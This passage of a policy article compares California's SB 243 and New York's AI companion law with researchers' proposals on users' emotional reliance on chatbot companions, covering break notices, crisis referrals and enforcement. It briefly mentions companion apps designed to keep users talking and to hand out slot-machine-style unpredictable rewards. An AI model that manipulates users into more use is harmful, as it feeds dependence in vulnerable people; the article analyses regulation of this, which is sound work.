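California and New York already have laws on AI companions, but neither legislature could have based its law on the published study. The text of New York's law dates from May 2025. California's legislature passed SB 243 on 11 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert. That was 15 days before the Aalto team posted the first version of its paper. The governor signed the bill in October, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

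Both laws deal mainly with suicide and self-harm, and cover little of what the researchers propose:

| Proposal | California's SB 243 | New York's companion law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pauses after long use | A reminder to take a break at least every three hours, only for users the company knows are minors | Nothing |
| Prompts towards offline contact | Nothing | Nothing |
| Check-ins on emotional reliance | Nothing | Nothing |
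| Detection of distress | Only for suicidal thoughts and self-harm | Only for suicidal thoughts and self-harm |
| Referral to human help | Crisis services | Crisis services |

In California, companies must have a procedure to stop their companions from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) explains that they must also refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a hotline or crisis text service, and publish the details of the procedure. New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) similarly requires "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help. Someone like P9, who was gradually losing interest in having friends, would not trigger either requirement.

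California's break reminder is also much weaker than the pauses the researchers have in mind. Under the current wording, given in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22602*, the app must remind minors to take a break and tell them that the chatbot is not human, but it doesn't have to stop the conversation. New York requires a notice for users of all ages at the start of a conversation (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours after that. But according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), this notice need only state that the user is not communicating with a human.

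Few people are likely to see the three-hour notices, since most regular users in the MIT survey kept their sessions under an hour. Some of the heaviest users would see them, but they may already know that they are talking to an AI. Yuan and colleagues recommend a different message, that the app is not a clinical service. This may be less obvious to someone who confides in it every night.

An earlier draft of SB 243 would have done more about heavy use. The draft required regular notices for all users, not just minors, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Companies would also have had to take reasonable steps to stop their companions from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. Section 22602 now contains neither rule. The rule against encouraging use would have addressed a problem that the Aalto team's proposals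 largely don't cover, since a break prompt achieves little if the rest of the app is designed to keep the user talking.

California went further for children in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed a set of child-safety bills that include limits on chatbot sessions, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). These limits are closer to the pauses that Yuan and colleagues suggest, but the Aalto team interviewed only adults, so the study has no direct evidence about how children would respond.

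The two states also enforce their companion laws differently. New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general, who can seek civil penalties, according to Fenwick's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. California also lets injured people sue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. The risk of lawsuits could give companies more reason to take the crisis rules seriously, but it may also encourage them to show a hotline number whenever a user seems even slightly sad.

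From July 2027, companies in California must report each year how many times they have referred users to crisis services, under AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*. A rise in that number could mean that more users were in distress, the app had more users or its software had become more sensitive. Finding out whether the referrals help would require following up with the people who received them.
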